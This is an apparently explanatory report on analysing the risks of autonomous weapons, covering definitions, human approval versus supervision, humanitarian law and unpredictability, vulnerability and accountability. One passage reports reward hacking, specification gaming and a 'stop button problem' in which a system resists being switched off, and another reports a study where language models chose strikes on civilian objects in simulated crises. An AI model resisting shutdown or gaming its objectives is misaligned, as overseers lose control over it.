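# Unpredictability, vulnerability and accountability in the risk analysis of autonomous weapons

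## Autonomous weapons and the three kinds of risk

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. Armed forces already use such weapons, some of them crude. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), includes mines, the guns that defend warships against missiles, the systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. An autonomous weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence, and mines use none.

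Governments have argued for more than a decade over whether these weapons need specific rules, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 treaty has 128 parties and restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. As the Turkish outlet Anews explains, it works through separate protocols, such as those on mines and blinding lasers, and its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that most others support. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons does the drafting. The group adopted a report in September 2026, and in November a review conference gave it two more years.

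### From activation to attack

In a hypothetical example, a commander sends 12 munitions to spend up to two hours searching 100 square kilometres for air-defence vehicles. The area contains five such vehicles and 1,000 others.

Before launch, people set the search area, the time limit and the target profile, which is the pattern of sensor data that the weapon treats as a target. Once the commander activates the weapon, it can strike without any further human decision. The munitions fly over the area, and their sensors may measure heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions, depending on the weapon. No sensor can directly measure whether something is an air-defence vehicle, so software compares the readings with the profile, and a close enough match triggers the attack. The ICRC explainer *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* states that the vehicle or the victim triggers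 the strike, rather than the user.

The commander knows at launch that there will be at most 12 strikes and that, if the weapon works properly, they will all fall inside the search area, within two hours, and on objects that resemble the profile. But the commander does not know which vehicles will be hit, on which roads or at exactly what time, because vehicles move and nobody has chosen the order in which the munitions will meet them. A gunner who shells a crossroads may not know who is standing there either, but does know where and when the shell should land.

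The matching is also imperfect. Suppose the sensor scans each vehicle once, accepts 90% of the real targets and wrongly accepts 0.5% of the others. On average, it will accept 4.5 of the five air-defence vehicles and five of the 1,000 others. The commander should expect about as many wrong strikes as correct ones, but cannot say in advance where any of them will fall.

### Three definitions and three weapons

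The GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems) gives its working definition in *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December. The definition covers an integrated system of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. In military language, to engage is to attack. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The ICRC's definition also rests on selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, but it specifies that information from sensors triggers the force, on the basis of a generalised target profile.

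These definitions are similar and differ mostly in borderline cases. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the GGE's chair put the word "identify" back into the draft. Each extra verb could narrow the category, since a state can argue that a human performs that task. To block the most obvious argument of this kind, the draft adds that a weapon stays in the category even if an operator set the parameters of the target. Despite the word "lethal", the draft also includes weapons that can be used without killing anyone. The disagreement is clearer over mines, which the ICRC counts as autonomous weapons, while the American directive does not apply to them.

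Three weapons in use are test cases for the wording. Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that many warships carry to defend against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it can fire without a sailor approving each burst. Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that searches for radar emissions and dives on their source. The third is a small attack drone with terminal guidance, like those used in Ukraine. A pilot picks out a vehicle on a video feed, and software steers the drone for the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

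| Weapon | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Department of Defense | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |
| Harpy searching an area | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Drone homing on the pilot's chosen target | Outside the definition | Semi-autonomous | Outside the definition |

The drone falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person has already chosen the individual target. The American directive classifies such weapons as semi-autonomous and lists terminal guidance as an example. The ICRC says that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not make a weapon autonomous.

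Harpy is harder to classify than the table shows. Under the directive, a weapon can be semi-autonomous if its operator chooses a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not if the operator chooses only a general class, such as every tank of one model. A crew that sends a Harpy to look for any radar of a certain type has chosen a class. Yet the directive also treats some homing munitions as semi-autonomous when the crew uses tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. On that reading, a munition's category could depend on how its crew uses it.

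The GGE's report of September 2026 leaves less room for this. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had declined to adopt proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. He added that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a class therefore still falls under the definition. A software update that let the terminal-guidance drone search for vehicles by itself would bring it under the definition too.

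Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think the category of autonomous weapons is too wide to be useful for most purposes. They point out that the usual definition includes decades-old missiles and, read literally, combat dogs. They also note that because it covers weapons that "can" select targets, it might exclude a weapon that malfunctions, which matters for safety. Their own base definition adds the words "machine-based" and "if properly functioning".

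Narrower definitions have a worse problem. British doctrine of 2017 reserved the term "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the defence ministry to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard require that an autonomous weapon be able to change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood reply that this makes autonomous weapons unlawful by definition, because nobody could test such a weapon adequately. Whether or not that reply is fair to Taddeo and Blanchard, a risk analyst has good reason to prefer the broad definition, because it leaves open how predictable a given weapon is, which the analyst is supposed to find out.

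The American definition is under revision. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. The ICRC's definition excludes tools that only help people decide.

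### Approval and supervision

People often say that a weapon has "a human in the loop" without distinguishing human approval from human supervision. Under human approval, the weapon attacks only after a person has approved that particular attack. Under human supervision, the weapon attacks by itself, and a person watching can stop it. If the person does nothing because they are distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming, the supervised weapon still attacks, but the weapon that needs approval does not.

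Supervision therefore does not make a weapon less autonomous. The American directive defines an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system" as one designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. Phalanx is a standard example. According to the ICRC, humans supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, and most of these weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. But a munition searching far beyond radio range may have no supervisor.

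The directive also does not require a human to approve each attack. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy. Practice may also be moving towards supervision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

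### What the law asks of the user

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of war, matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify targets, minimize civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

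All three bind people, and the user of an autonomous weapon has to make the legal judgements before knowing what the weapon will strike. The ICRC concludes that the commander must be satisfied, when activating the weapon, that every strike it might make within the area and period of its use will be lawful. It considers this possible only under strict limits on targets, area, duration and number of strikes.

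The risk depends heavily on the type of target. An air-defence vehicle is a military objective by its nature and will still be one in two hours. A civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed to reach the front is a military objective only while they are using it, so a weapon that uses the lorry's shape as its target profile may attack a lorry with a family inside. The example weapon has the first, easier kind of target, and its legal difficulty comes from the 1,000 other vehicles.

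### Risk, and the three risks

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The American directive covers both by requiring designers to minimise the "probability and consequences" of failures. In the example, a strike on at least one wrong vehicle is close to certain, but its severity depends on what is hit, which could be anything from an empty van to a full bus. A strike on a neighbouring country's patrol might be very unlikely and still deserve more attention, because it could start a war.

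The directive's term for such strikes is "unintended engagements", which means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. Under the directive, the risk of these engagements should be reduced to "acceptable levels", not necessarily to zero, while the weapon still does its job. Measurement cannot determine which levels are acceptable, so someone has to decide.

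Analysts divide up the dangers in different ways, but three risks recur.

Unpredictability is the degree to which the people responsible cannot foresee what the weapon will do, or with what effects, in the circumstances of use. Suppose that a town in the search area is full of mobile cranes, that a raised boom resembles a missile launcher in the sensor data, and that the test range had no cranes. The munitions attack a building site, although nothing has broken and nobody has interfered. The 0.5% error rate was accurate on the range, but knowing it did little to help the commander foresee errors in the town. The ICRC considers unpredictability worst in weapons whose workings nobody can explain and weapons that keep learning after launch. It likens using them to firing blind and wants a treaty to prohibit them.

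A weapon is vulnerable if an adversary or a hostile environment can make it fail, for example through jamming, deception or intrusion. In the example, the enemy broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals, and the munitions miscalculate their position and search a village 15 kilometres outside the area the commander approved. A weapon that behaves very predictably on a test range can still fail this way. The ICRC regards autonomous weapons as inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because an enemy is working to defeat them.

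Accountability means being able to identify a person or state that must explain and answer for harm, and the risk is that no one can be identified. Suppose one of the munitions destroys an ambulance. The commander relied on the test report, the testers had certified the weapon for open desert, the manufacturer had met its contract, and the operator could not have foreseen the strike. Each has a plausible excuse, and an investigator may find no one to charge. Under the GGE's draft of December 2025, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out blaming the munition, but leaves open which of the four parties should answer for the ambulance, or whether the state should answer in their place.

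The third risk, a lack of accountability, differs in kind from the other two because it is not a way for a weapon to fail. It concerns what happens after the harm, although people who never expect to answer for a strike may well take less care before launching one. The directive's long list of causes of failure therefore omits it, but covers unpredictability and vulnerability fairly well, with entries that include coding errors, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

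## Defining the system and choosing the risk categories

Before estimating any risk, an analyst has to decide what counts as the system, what to compare it with and which kinds of risk to look for. These choices can change the result a great deal.

The example weapon is the hypothetical set of 12 munitions from the previous section, which search for five air-defence vehicles among 1,000 others. Their sensor accepts 90% of the targets and wrongly accepts 0.5% of the other vehicles (its false acceptance rate). To keep the arithmetic simple, we also assume that the munitions meet vehicles in random order, that one munition attacks each accepted vehicle and that none misses.

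### The munition or the mission

The narrowest unit of analysis is the munition alone. This is practical because a laboratory can test a munition and a buyer can write "90%" and "0.5%" into a contract. But a commander cannot predict the number of wrong strikes from those two percentages alone, because it also depends on what else is in the area.

The expected number of wrong strikes from the same munition depends on where it is used. In a desert with five air-defence vehicles and only 20 others, the commander should expect one wrong strike in every ten missions. In the original area, the commander should expect about five per mission. Near a port city with 10,000 other vehicles, the sensor would wrongly accept about 50 of them as targets, far more than 12 munitions can attack, and about 11 of the 12 strikes would be wrong.

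The 0.5% may also change. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*, a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warn that a system good enough for the desert may do worse in snow. They add that interactions between AI components in larger systems can produce new kinds of failure. Testing each component separately would not reveal these failures.

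A wider definition of the system includes the operator. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) argues that control over an autonomous system depends on the operator's ability to predict what it will do in its environment and to correct it when it goes wrong. Both abilities depend on the operator as well as the machine. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car with a steering wheel, which may help an attentive driver at low speed but gives a distracted driver only the illusion of control in dense traffic at highway speed.

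*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study by the research centre CNA for the US Navy, includes mission duration and geographic extent among its 13 categories of risk, because a long or wide-ranging mission can invalidate the assessment made before launch. In the example, the figure of 1,000 other vehicles is a forecast. If a road reopens and 600 more drive through the search area, the expected number of false acceptances rises from five to eight.

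Including the enemy in the system can raise the estimate of one risk while lowering another. Suppose the enemy sets out 20 decoys that the sensor accepts as readily as real air-defence vehicles. The sensor now accepts about 18 decoys, along with 4.5 real targets and five other vehicles, and there are too few munitions to hit them all. On average, the munitions hit only two real targets instead of 4.5, and about two other vehicles instead of five. The decoys make the weapon much less effective but somewhat safer for civilians, so an analyst who includes the enemy must also say which harm they are counting.

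For a commander deciding whether to launch, the right unit of analysis is the whole mission, including the munitions, the people using them, the place, the time and the enemy. But the result applies only to that mission, and nobody can test every combination in advance. A buyer needs a more general analysis. Stumborg and colleagues tried to serve both by writing 565 questions that engineers can turn into contract requirements and commanders can use as a checklist before an operation. Scharre also recommends looking at all the weapons of the same type in use at one time, since a software flaw in one is probably in all of them.

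### Compared with what?

Even with five wrong strikes, the example weapon might be better than the alternatives. The table below compares it with three of them. In the version with human approval, an operator looks at a picture before each strike and rejects four in five wrong matches, but also one in ten right ones. The artillery fires at reported positions. These figures are hypothetical too.

| Option | Air-defence vehicles hit | Other vehicles hit |
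|---|---|---|
| Example weapon | 4.5 | 5 |
| Same munitions with human approval | 4 | 1 |
| Artillery | 3 | 10 |
| No attack | 0 | 0 |

The example weapon compares well with the artillery but poorly with the version that has human approval. Not attacking spares all the other vehicles, but it leaves five air-defence vehicles able to shoot down aircraft.

Scharre compares autonomous weapons with equivalent weapons that keep a human in the loop. He considers four ways of attacking a radar. Two are single-use munitions: HARM, a semi-autonomous homing missile, and Harpy, which searches a wide area by itself. The other two are hypothetical drones that return after the attack, one semi-autonomous and one fully autonomous. He assumes that all four have the same type of sensor and targeting software, so any remaining difference in risk must come from the autonomy or the type of vehicle.

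This is a good way to isolate the effect of autonomy. It is less useful to a commander whose radio links are jammed, because the operator can't approve a strike without seeing the picture. Jamming is one of the main reasons to want autonomy. The commander's real alternatives may then be artillery, a piloted aircraft or no attack, so the analyst should compare the weapon with those.

Autonomous weapons can also be compared with human soldiers, and people who are optimistic about the weapons tend to favour this comparison. Scharre accepts that soldiers kill civilians and their own comrades by mistake, and that some commit atrocities on purpose. But the comparison is fair only if the soldiers have the same task. A patrol that inspects ten vehicles at a checkpoint can make fewer mistakes in total than munitions that scan 1,005, even if the patrol is wrong more often per vehicle.

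Campaigners usually compare a world with autonomous weapons to a world without them. Jones (2021), in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, published by the Future of Life Institute, claims that the risks "significantly outweigh any benefits". But on mass destruction, Jones instead compares swarms of small armed drones with guns, arguing that an army that buys twice as many guns needs twice as many soldiers to fire them, whereas one person could activate a whole swarm. This argument is about scale and would hold even if each drone made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

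Other analysts argue that a risk analysis should also consider what would be lost by not using the technology. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development takes this view of AI in general, and Stumborg and colleagues ask whether autonomy brings enough military advantage, which may include less harm to civilians, to justify the added risk. The options should still include not attacking, because the rule of proportionality sometimes requires it.

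### Six lists of risks

*AI and International Security*, another UNIDIR report (Puscas, 2023), sorts the risks of AI into two clusters: risks of the technology, including safety failures, cyberattacks and problems in how people work with the machine, and risks to global security, including miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. Because Puscas was laying the groundwork for confidence-building measures, such as the notifications states use to try to reassure each other, she concentrated on how AI might lead to armed conflict. Her taxonomy has no heading for accountability.

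The two clusters are not fully separate, as Puscas acknowledges. In one of her scenarios, a reconnaissance drone near a tense border fails to interpret a landscape of mountains, lakes and villages, and strays into the neighbouring country's airspace. The neighbour takes this for an attack, so a safety failure leads to escalation.

Two years later, Persi Paoli and colleagues, including Puscas, divided the field differently, into technological challenges, security challenges, and legal, policy and ethical challenges. They still put cyberattacks and operators' misuse of the system under technology, but they now include the "accountability gap" under law.

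*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), written in response to the GGE's 2024 draft text, lists nine technical risks and pairs each with an assumption that it undermines. One risk is degradation, in which a system becomes less accurate as the war changes, perhaps because soldiers start wearing different uniforms. This undermines the assumption that rigorous testing before deployment is enough. Nearly all nine risks are reasons why a weapon might do something unexpected, and none is an enemy attack.

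The list also splits some problems into narrow categories. Colijn and Podar separate reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted, from specification gaming, in which it exploits a loophole in its rules. Puscas treats reward hacking as one kind of specification problem. Other entries apply only to machines more sophisticated than the example weapon. One is the "stop button problem", in which a system resists being switched off because that would interfere with its mission. The example weapon only compares sensor readings with a target profile, and has no plan that a recall order could disrupt.

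Others separate software bugs, changing conditions, hacking and human error, but Scharre treats them all as causes of a single problem, the loss of effective control. He defines risk as the probability and consequences of that loss. He deliberately leaves out legal and moral accountability, and assumes that commanders can use autonomous weapons lawfully in at least some situations.

The people in a wrongly attacked vehicle suffer the same harm whether a bug or a hacker caused the attack, which is a reason to put both in one risk category. But testers can sometimes estimate how often a bug will cause a failure, whereas an enemy can choose the worst moment to attack and repeat a trick that works. An analyst who merges the two may therefore use a failure rate from peacetime tests to estimate the risk in war.

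Jones includes unpredictability and a lack of accountability among the ten reasons. The other eight are escalation, proliferation, lower barriers to war, mass destruction, the targeting of particular groups, an arms race, violations of humanitarian law and the moral objection to letting algorithms decide who dies. Jones does not list hacking, perhaps because the risk of it is as much a reason to engineer the weapons better as to ban them.

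Stumborg and colleagues gathered their questions from hundreds of documents by both supporters and opponents of autonomy in weapons. Accountability is prominent in the resulting categories. One requires that a human be legally accountable at all times, and another requires logs of what the system did, partly so investigators can establish who was responsible.

| Source | Main division | Unpredictability | Vulnerability to attack | Accountability |
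|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puscas | Technology; global security | Under safety | Separate category | No category |
| Persi Paoli and colleagues | Technology; security; law, policy and ethics | Under technology | Under technology | Under law |
| Colijn and Podar | Nine technical risks | Most of the list | No category | In passing |
| Scharre | Probability and consequences of losing control | Central | One cause among several | Deliberately excluded |
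| Jones | Ten reasons for a ban | Separate reason | No category | Separate reason |
| Stumborg and colleagues | 13 categories | Mainly under testing and training | No category of its own | Separate category |

The division into unpredictability, vulnerability and accountability is common, but it is not an agreed standard. None of the six works uses exactly these three headings, and only the categories used by Persi Paoli and colleagues clearly cover all three. Puscas says that there are "many possible ways" to classify the risks and describes two others. In 2020, the American research organisation RAND divided them into ethical and legal, operational, and strategic risks. A British list from 2023 instead followed the stages of a system's life, from design to long-term use.

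The three categories are useful because each calls for different evidence. Analysts need to test the weapon in varied conditions to assess unpredictability, have people try to defeat it to assess vulnerability, and study law and the chain of command to assess accountability. But the categories leave out risks such as escalation and proliferation. An analyst can treat escalation as part of the severity of a strike, as with the neighbouring country's patrol in the previous section. Proliferation is harder to include because it depends on who will own such weapons in ten years, so it needs a separate analysis.

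### One strike under three headings

Suppose one of the 1,000 other vehicles is a lorry carrying a rig for drilling wells. With the mast folded down, the lorry's shape and heat resemble a missile launcher's, but it emits no radar signals. The munition's software normally requires shape, heat and radio emissions to match the target profile. The enemy is jamming the radio band, so the software ignores the radio reading and relies on the other two. A munition destroys the lorry and kills its driver.

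This strike belongs under unpredictability because nobody using the weapon had reason to expect the result. The testers had tried the munition against drilling lorries and under jamming, but never both at once.

It also belongs under vulnerability, because the jamming removed the one reading that would have saved the driver. The enemy may not have intended this and may only have wanted to hide its launchers.

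It also raises the problem of accountability. The programmers wrote the rule about ignoring a jammed sensor because the contract required the munition to keep working under jamming. The testers completed the agreed test programme, and the commander relied on a report that did not mention the combination. An inquiry might conclude that each of them acted reasonably.

Scharre would count the strike as a single loss of control. In Puscas's taxonomy, it would involve both a safety failure and an attack on the system, and also a possible risk of escalation if the lorry was across a border. Jones could cite the strike under unpredictability, accountability and humanitarian law.

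Because the categories overlap, adding their totals can count some strikes twice. Suppose an analyst simulates 100 missions and finds 600 wrong strikes. Of these, 70 involve circumstances that nobody foresaw and 60 involve enemy interference, including 30 that involve both. Adding the two categories gives 130, but the correct count is 100. It is safer to record each strike once, note every cause that applies, and ask separately who would be accountable for it.

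The other 500 strikes are ordinary sensor errors that involve no enemy and occur at the rate expected from the tests. They concern reliability, which is how often the weapon performs as specified under stated conditions. A commander who launches the munitions knowing that about five wrong strikes are likely cannot call them unforeseen. Such errors do not clearly fit under any of the three headings, although they make up most of the wrong strikes here.

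Overlapping risks can also share a remedy. If the software had been set to cancel an attack whenever jamming removed a sensor reading, the driver would have survived, whichever risk category the analyst chose. But the enemy could then have stopped all 12 munitions with a jammer.

### Is "AI" too broad a category?

Several of these lists make claims about AI in general. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object that the term covers so many different systems that a criticism of one often does not apply to another. They go through military uses of AI one by one to show this.

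A common worry about software that recommends targets is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This worry hardly applies to a munition that makes no recommendations. For weapons with limited autonomy, Wood and colleagues expect mostly problems with reliability, predictability and mistaken targets. Autonomous aircraft that accompany a human pilot may overload the pilot's attention. For armed swarms, another concern is what a drone does when it loses contact with the others. Maintenance software may learn too little about the worst failures, because the data were lost with the aircraft.

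Wood and colleagues apply the same approach to a single missile, the South Korean Cheongeom, whose targeting algorithm reportedly learned from more than 800,000 images. They calculate that this many images would make less than ten hours of film, and they doubt that it is enough. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since well-chosen still images vary far more than successive frames of a film, and they accept that the developers probably chose the images with care. Still, someone could settle this question by examining the images, unlike most questions about whether "AI" is reliable.

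The best opposing case, published a year earlier, is *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), which argues that military systems built on machine learning share certain risks, whatever their purpose. Their workings are hard to interpret, their performance can drift after deployment, and they can fail in unfamiliar surroundings. A model trained in forests, for instance, may misidentify vehicles in a desert.

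Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose two criteria for a class of systems that needs stricter oversight. The system must depend on machine learning or similar methods that bring risks specific to AI, and at least one capability that needs those methods must contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force. Unlike the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon, these criteria exclude early versions of Harpy, which they describe as predictable, and include software that only advises a commander.

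The first criterion is partly circular, because a system qualifies by having AI-specific risks and the paper then concludes that qualifying systems have them. The two positions are also closer than they look, since Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not defend claims about "AI" as a whole, and Wood and colleagues do not deny that similar systems can fail in similar ways. The relevance of a known failure depends on whether the mechanism behind it is present in the weapon under study. If the example weapon's software learned its target profile from images, evidence about other image classifiers, including civilian ones, is relevant. If the software compares radar signals with a fixed list, most of that evidence is irrelevant, and the analyst would do better to find out whether any civilian radars transmit similar signals.

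## Judging whether the weapon's behaviour can be foreseen

An assessor can judge much of a weapon's unpredictability before anyone has counted its errors, mostly by finding out what the weapon will encounter in the search area and how it will respond. But people who argue about whether a weapon is predictable often mean different things by the word.

### Three senses of "predictable"

Much of the later debate draws on *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study of military AI. It describes a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. The drone is technically predictable, meaning that it performs in use as it did in tests, and it rarely fails. But its operators do not know what is in the tunnels, so they cannot say when it will turn or how far it will go. Holland Michel calls this operational unpredictability and finds some of it in every autonomous system, because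 such systems have to deal with situations their operators cannot anticipate.

Predictability can also refer to outcomes. The drone's operators cannot predict its route, but they may be fairly sure that it will bring back a usable map.

For the example weapon, technical predictability is about whether the sensor's test results will still hold outside the test range. Operational predictability is about which vehicles the munitions will attack, and in what order. The outcome is the number of air-defence vehicles destroyed and the harm to everyone else. A commander who has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage needs to predict the outcome, and can do so without knowing the order of the strikes. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a research field of that name, similarly concentrates on anticipating key indicators such as performance and safety.

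Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, accepts that nobody can know in advance exactly what the tunnel drone will do, but does not think this matters much. Nobody can know exactly what soldiers who go into a tunnel will do either. Even a simple computer program that always gives the same output for the same input is unpredictable in this way, because nobody knows which inputs it will receive. Wood therefore asks whether people can predict what a system will do given particular inputs.

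That is a good test for an engineer, but predicting the outcome requires both knowing how the weapon responds and forecasting what it will encounter. An engineer might know for certain that the munitions will attack any crane with a raised boom, but this does not help a commander who has no idea that the town is full of cranes.

Even then, a correct response can be a surprise. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" Their "predictability problem" covers correct results as well as errors, because a result can follow logically from the way a system works without anyone having foreseen it. For example, if an air-defence vehicle breaks down beside a field hospital, a munition that destroys it has matched the target profile correctly, but the commander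 would never have chosen that strike. Taddeo and colleagues doubt that better engineering could remove the problem, because even a system with no detectable errors at launch may later produce outcomes that are formally correct but unwanted.

### Which vehicle, and what kind of vehicle

The commander could judge the attack lawful without knowing which of the five air-defence vehicles the munitions would hit first, if every strike were certain to fall on one of them and no civilians were nearby. Not knowing what kind of thing the munitions will hit is much more serious, because a commander who cannot rule out that they will hit a bus has to assume that they will or guess.

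The same overall error rate can come from different patterns of error. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 other vehicles are fire engines. A rate of 0.5% could mean that the software makes rare mistakes scattered evenly over all 1,000 vehicles, or that it accepts half of the fire engines and nothing else. Both patterns produce five wrong strikes on average, and a test report that gives only the overall rate would look the same for both.

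If nobody knows about the problem with fire engines, the second pattern is worse, because the munitions may destroy half of the district's fire service. But if the testers have noticed it, the second pattern is easier to deal with than scattered mistakes, which give the commander nothing specific to avoid. The commander can keep the munitions away from the fire station, or the engineers can change the profile.

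The same distinction helps in assessing the common ethical objection that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. In *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the political philosopher Leveringhaus finds that some arguments for a ban fail to show a moral difference between autonomous weapons and older ones, but he concludes that autonomous weapons are currently problematic because they lack predictability. If this means that nobody knows which target they will hit, the objection also applies to much artillery. It is stronger if nobody knows what kind of thing they will hit, and whether that is so depends on the weapon.

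### Predictable but not understandable

Understandability is how well people can grasp why a system does what it does. Holland Michel treats it as a separate requirement because people want AI both to do what they expect and to do it for reasons they can understand.

A weapon can meet one requirement without the other. A pressure mine is easy to understand, since it explodes when enough weight presses on it, but the soldier who buries it cannot foresee who will set it off or in which year.

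Wood uses army dogs as an example of the reverse. A handler cannot see into an army dog's mind but, after training with it for years, can usually predict what it will do and knows when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs better but be worse at predicting what that particular dog will do. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including one that means Buddy has found something to roll in. A stranger with a written guide to the six would struggle to tell them apart, because the guide describes some sniffing as faster than usual and the stranger does not know what is usual. Wood concludes that armies should give each advanced AI system a dedicated handler who knows it well.

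The analogy with dogs is hard to apply to the example weapon. Each munition destroys itself in its first attack, so nobody can learn its behaviour over years of use, and it may be far out of radio range when it starts to go wrong. But munitions are easier to predict than dogs in one way, because every copy of the same software should respond in the same way to the same readings. A crew could become familiar with the type in training, at least until the manufacturer updates the software.

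### Where unpredictability comes from

The table lists four features of a weapon and its mission that make the outcome harder to foresee. The first two affect what the weapon will encounter, and the other two affect how it will respond.

| Source of unpredictability | What an assessor asks |
|---|---|
| Open surroundings | What else in the area could match the target profile? Have the testers tried it? |
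| Long searches over wide areas | How much can change between launch and the last strike? Would anyone notice? |
| Opaque learned models | Did people write the target profile, or did software learn it from examples? Can anyone list the conditions that lead to mistakes? |
| Learning during use | Can the software change after the tests? If so, within what limits? |

A munition over a town is harder to predict than a ship's gun that fires at fast objects over the open sea, because it encounters many more kinds of things. As Wood notes, developers cannot train a system on every situation from every angle and in all weathers, so it will almost always be able to behave in some ways they did not expect. In a UNIDIR announcement of another study, on problems with data, Holland Michel called the failures of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

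That may be true of an individual failure, but an assessor can often foresee where failures are likely. One way is to list the types of vehicle in the search area and mark those the testers tried. Suppose the tested types account for 850 of the 1,000 other vehicles, and the remaining 150 are mostly cranes and farm machinery. There is no evidence that the 0.5% figure holds for those 150. If it does, they will add less than one wrong match to the total. If the sensor accepts 10% of them, they will add 15, and about ten of the 12 munitions will hit the wrong vehicle. The assessor does not know which figure is right, but knows to test the sensor on these types next.

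During a long search over a wide area, the commander's picture of the traffic goes out of date quickly. A square search area for the example weapon would be ten kilometres across, and a car at 60 kilometres an hour could cross it in ten minutes. If one vehicle in ten leaves every half-hour and another takes its place, then after two hours about 34% of the vehicles (1 − 0.9⁴) will be ones that nobody saw before launch. After 12 hours, the figure will be 92%.

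This turnover does little harm if the new vehicles resemble those that left. It becomes dangerous if the mix changes, for example when school buses appear in the afternoon or a convoy of families flees along the main road. Four half-hour searches, with a fresh look at the area before each launch, would keep the share of unseen vehicles at about 10%. But the commander would need an aircraft or a satellite for each look, and the enemy's air-defence vehicles may keep aircraft away.

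A wider area has a similar effect, because it usually includes more kinds of place. The testers may have covered the desert thoroughly but left out the market town at its edge.

**Opaque learned models.** If people wrote the example weapon's target profile as rules about length, height and heat, an engineer could find the problem by comparing those rules with a crane's dimensions, without running the software. If the software instead learned the profile from thousands of images, the engineer would probably have to test it on cranes to find the problem.

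*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when someone with enough skill and time could understand it, but its users lack the training or the model has too many connections to trace in practice. It is opaque in principle when no one can understand it, including its developers. Wood and Rebera think almost every model that learns from large datasets is opaque in both ways.

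They also explain why opacity is worse in an autonomous weapon. Suppose security guards use an opaque system to flag threats, and it flags an unarmed man. A guard looks at the video, sees that he has no weapon and does nothing. If the same software controls a weapon, the weapon may attack him. Users could try to prevent this by restricting where the weapon operates, but they may not know what mistakes to guard against.

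Opacity does not always matter this much. Wood points to the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI pilots reliably outperformed humans in several areas of air combat. These systems were almost certainly opaque, but a duel between two fighter jets has far fewer chances of mistaking the target than the 1,000 in the case of the example weapon.

Two opaque models may also behave quite differently on the same task. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, choose military actions in 90 simulated crises. Llama selected an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. Developers have since replaced all three models, and Drinkall was studying software that helps commanders to plan, which is very different from a munition's sensor. Still, an assessor should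 be reluctant to assume that approval of a weapon with one model is good evidence of how the same weapon would behave with another.

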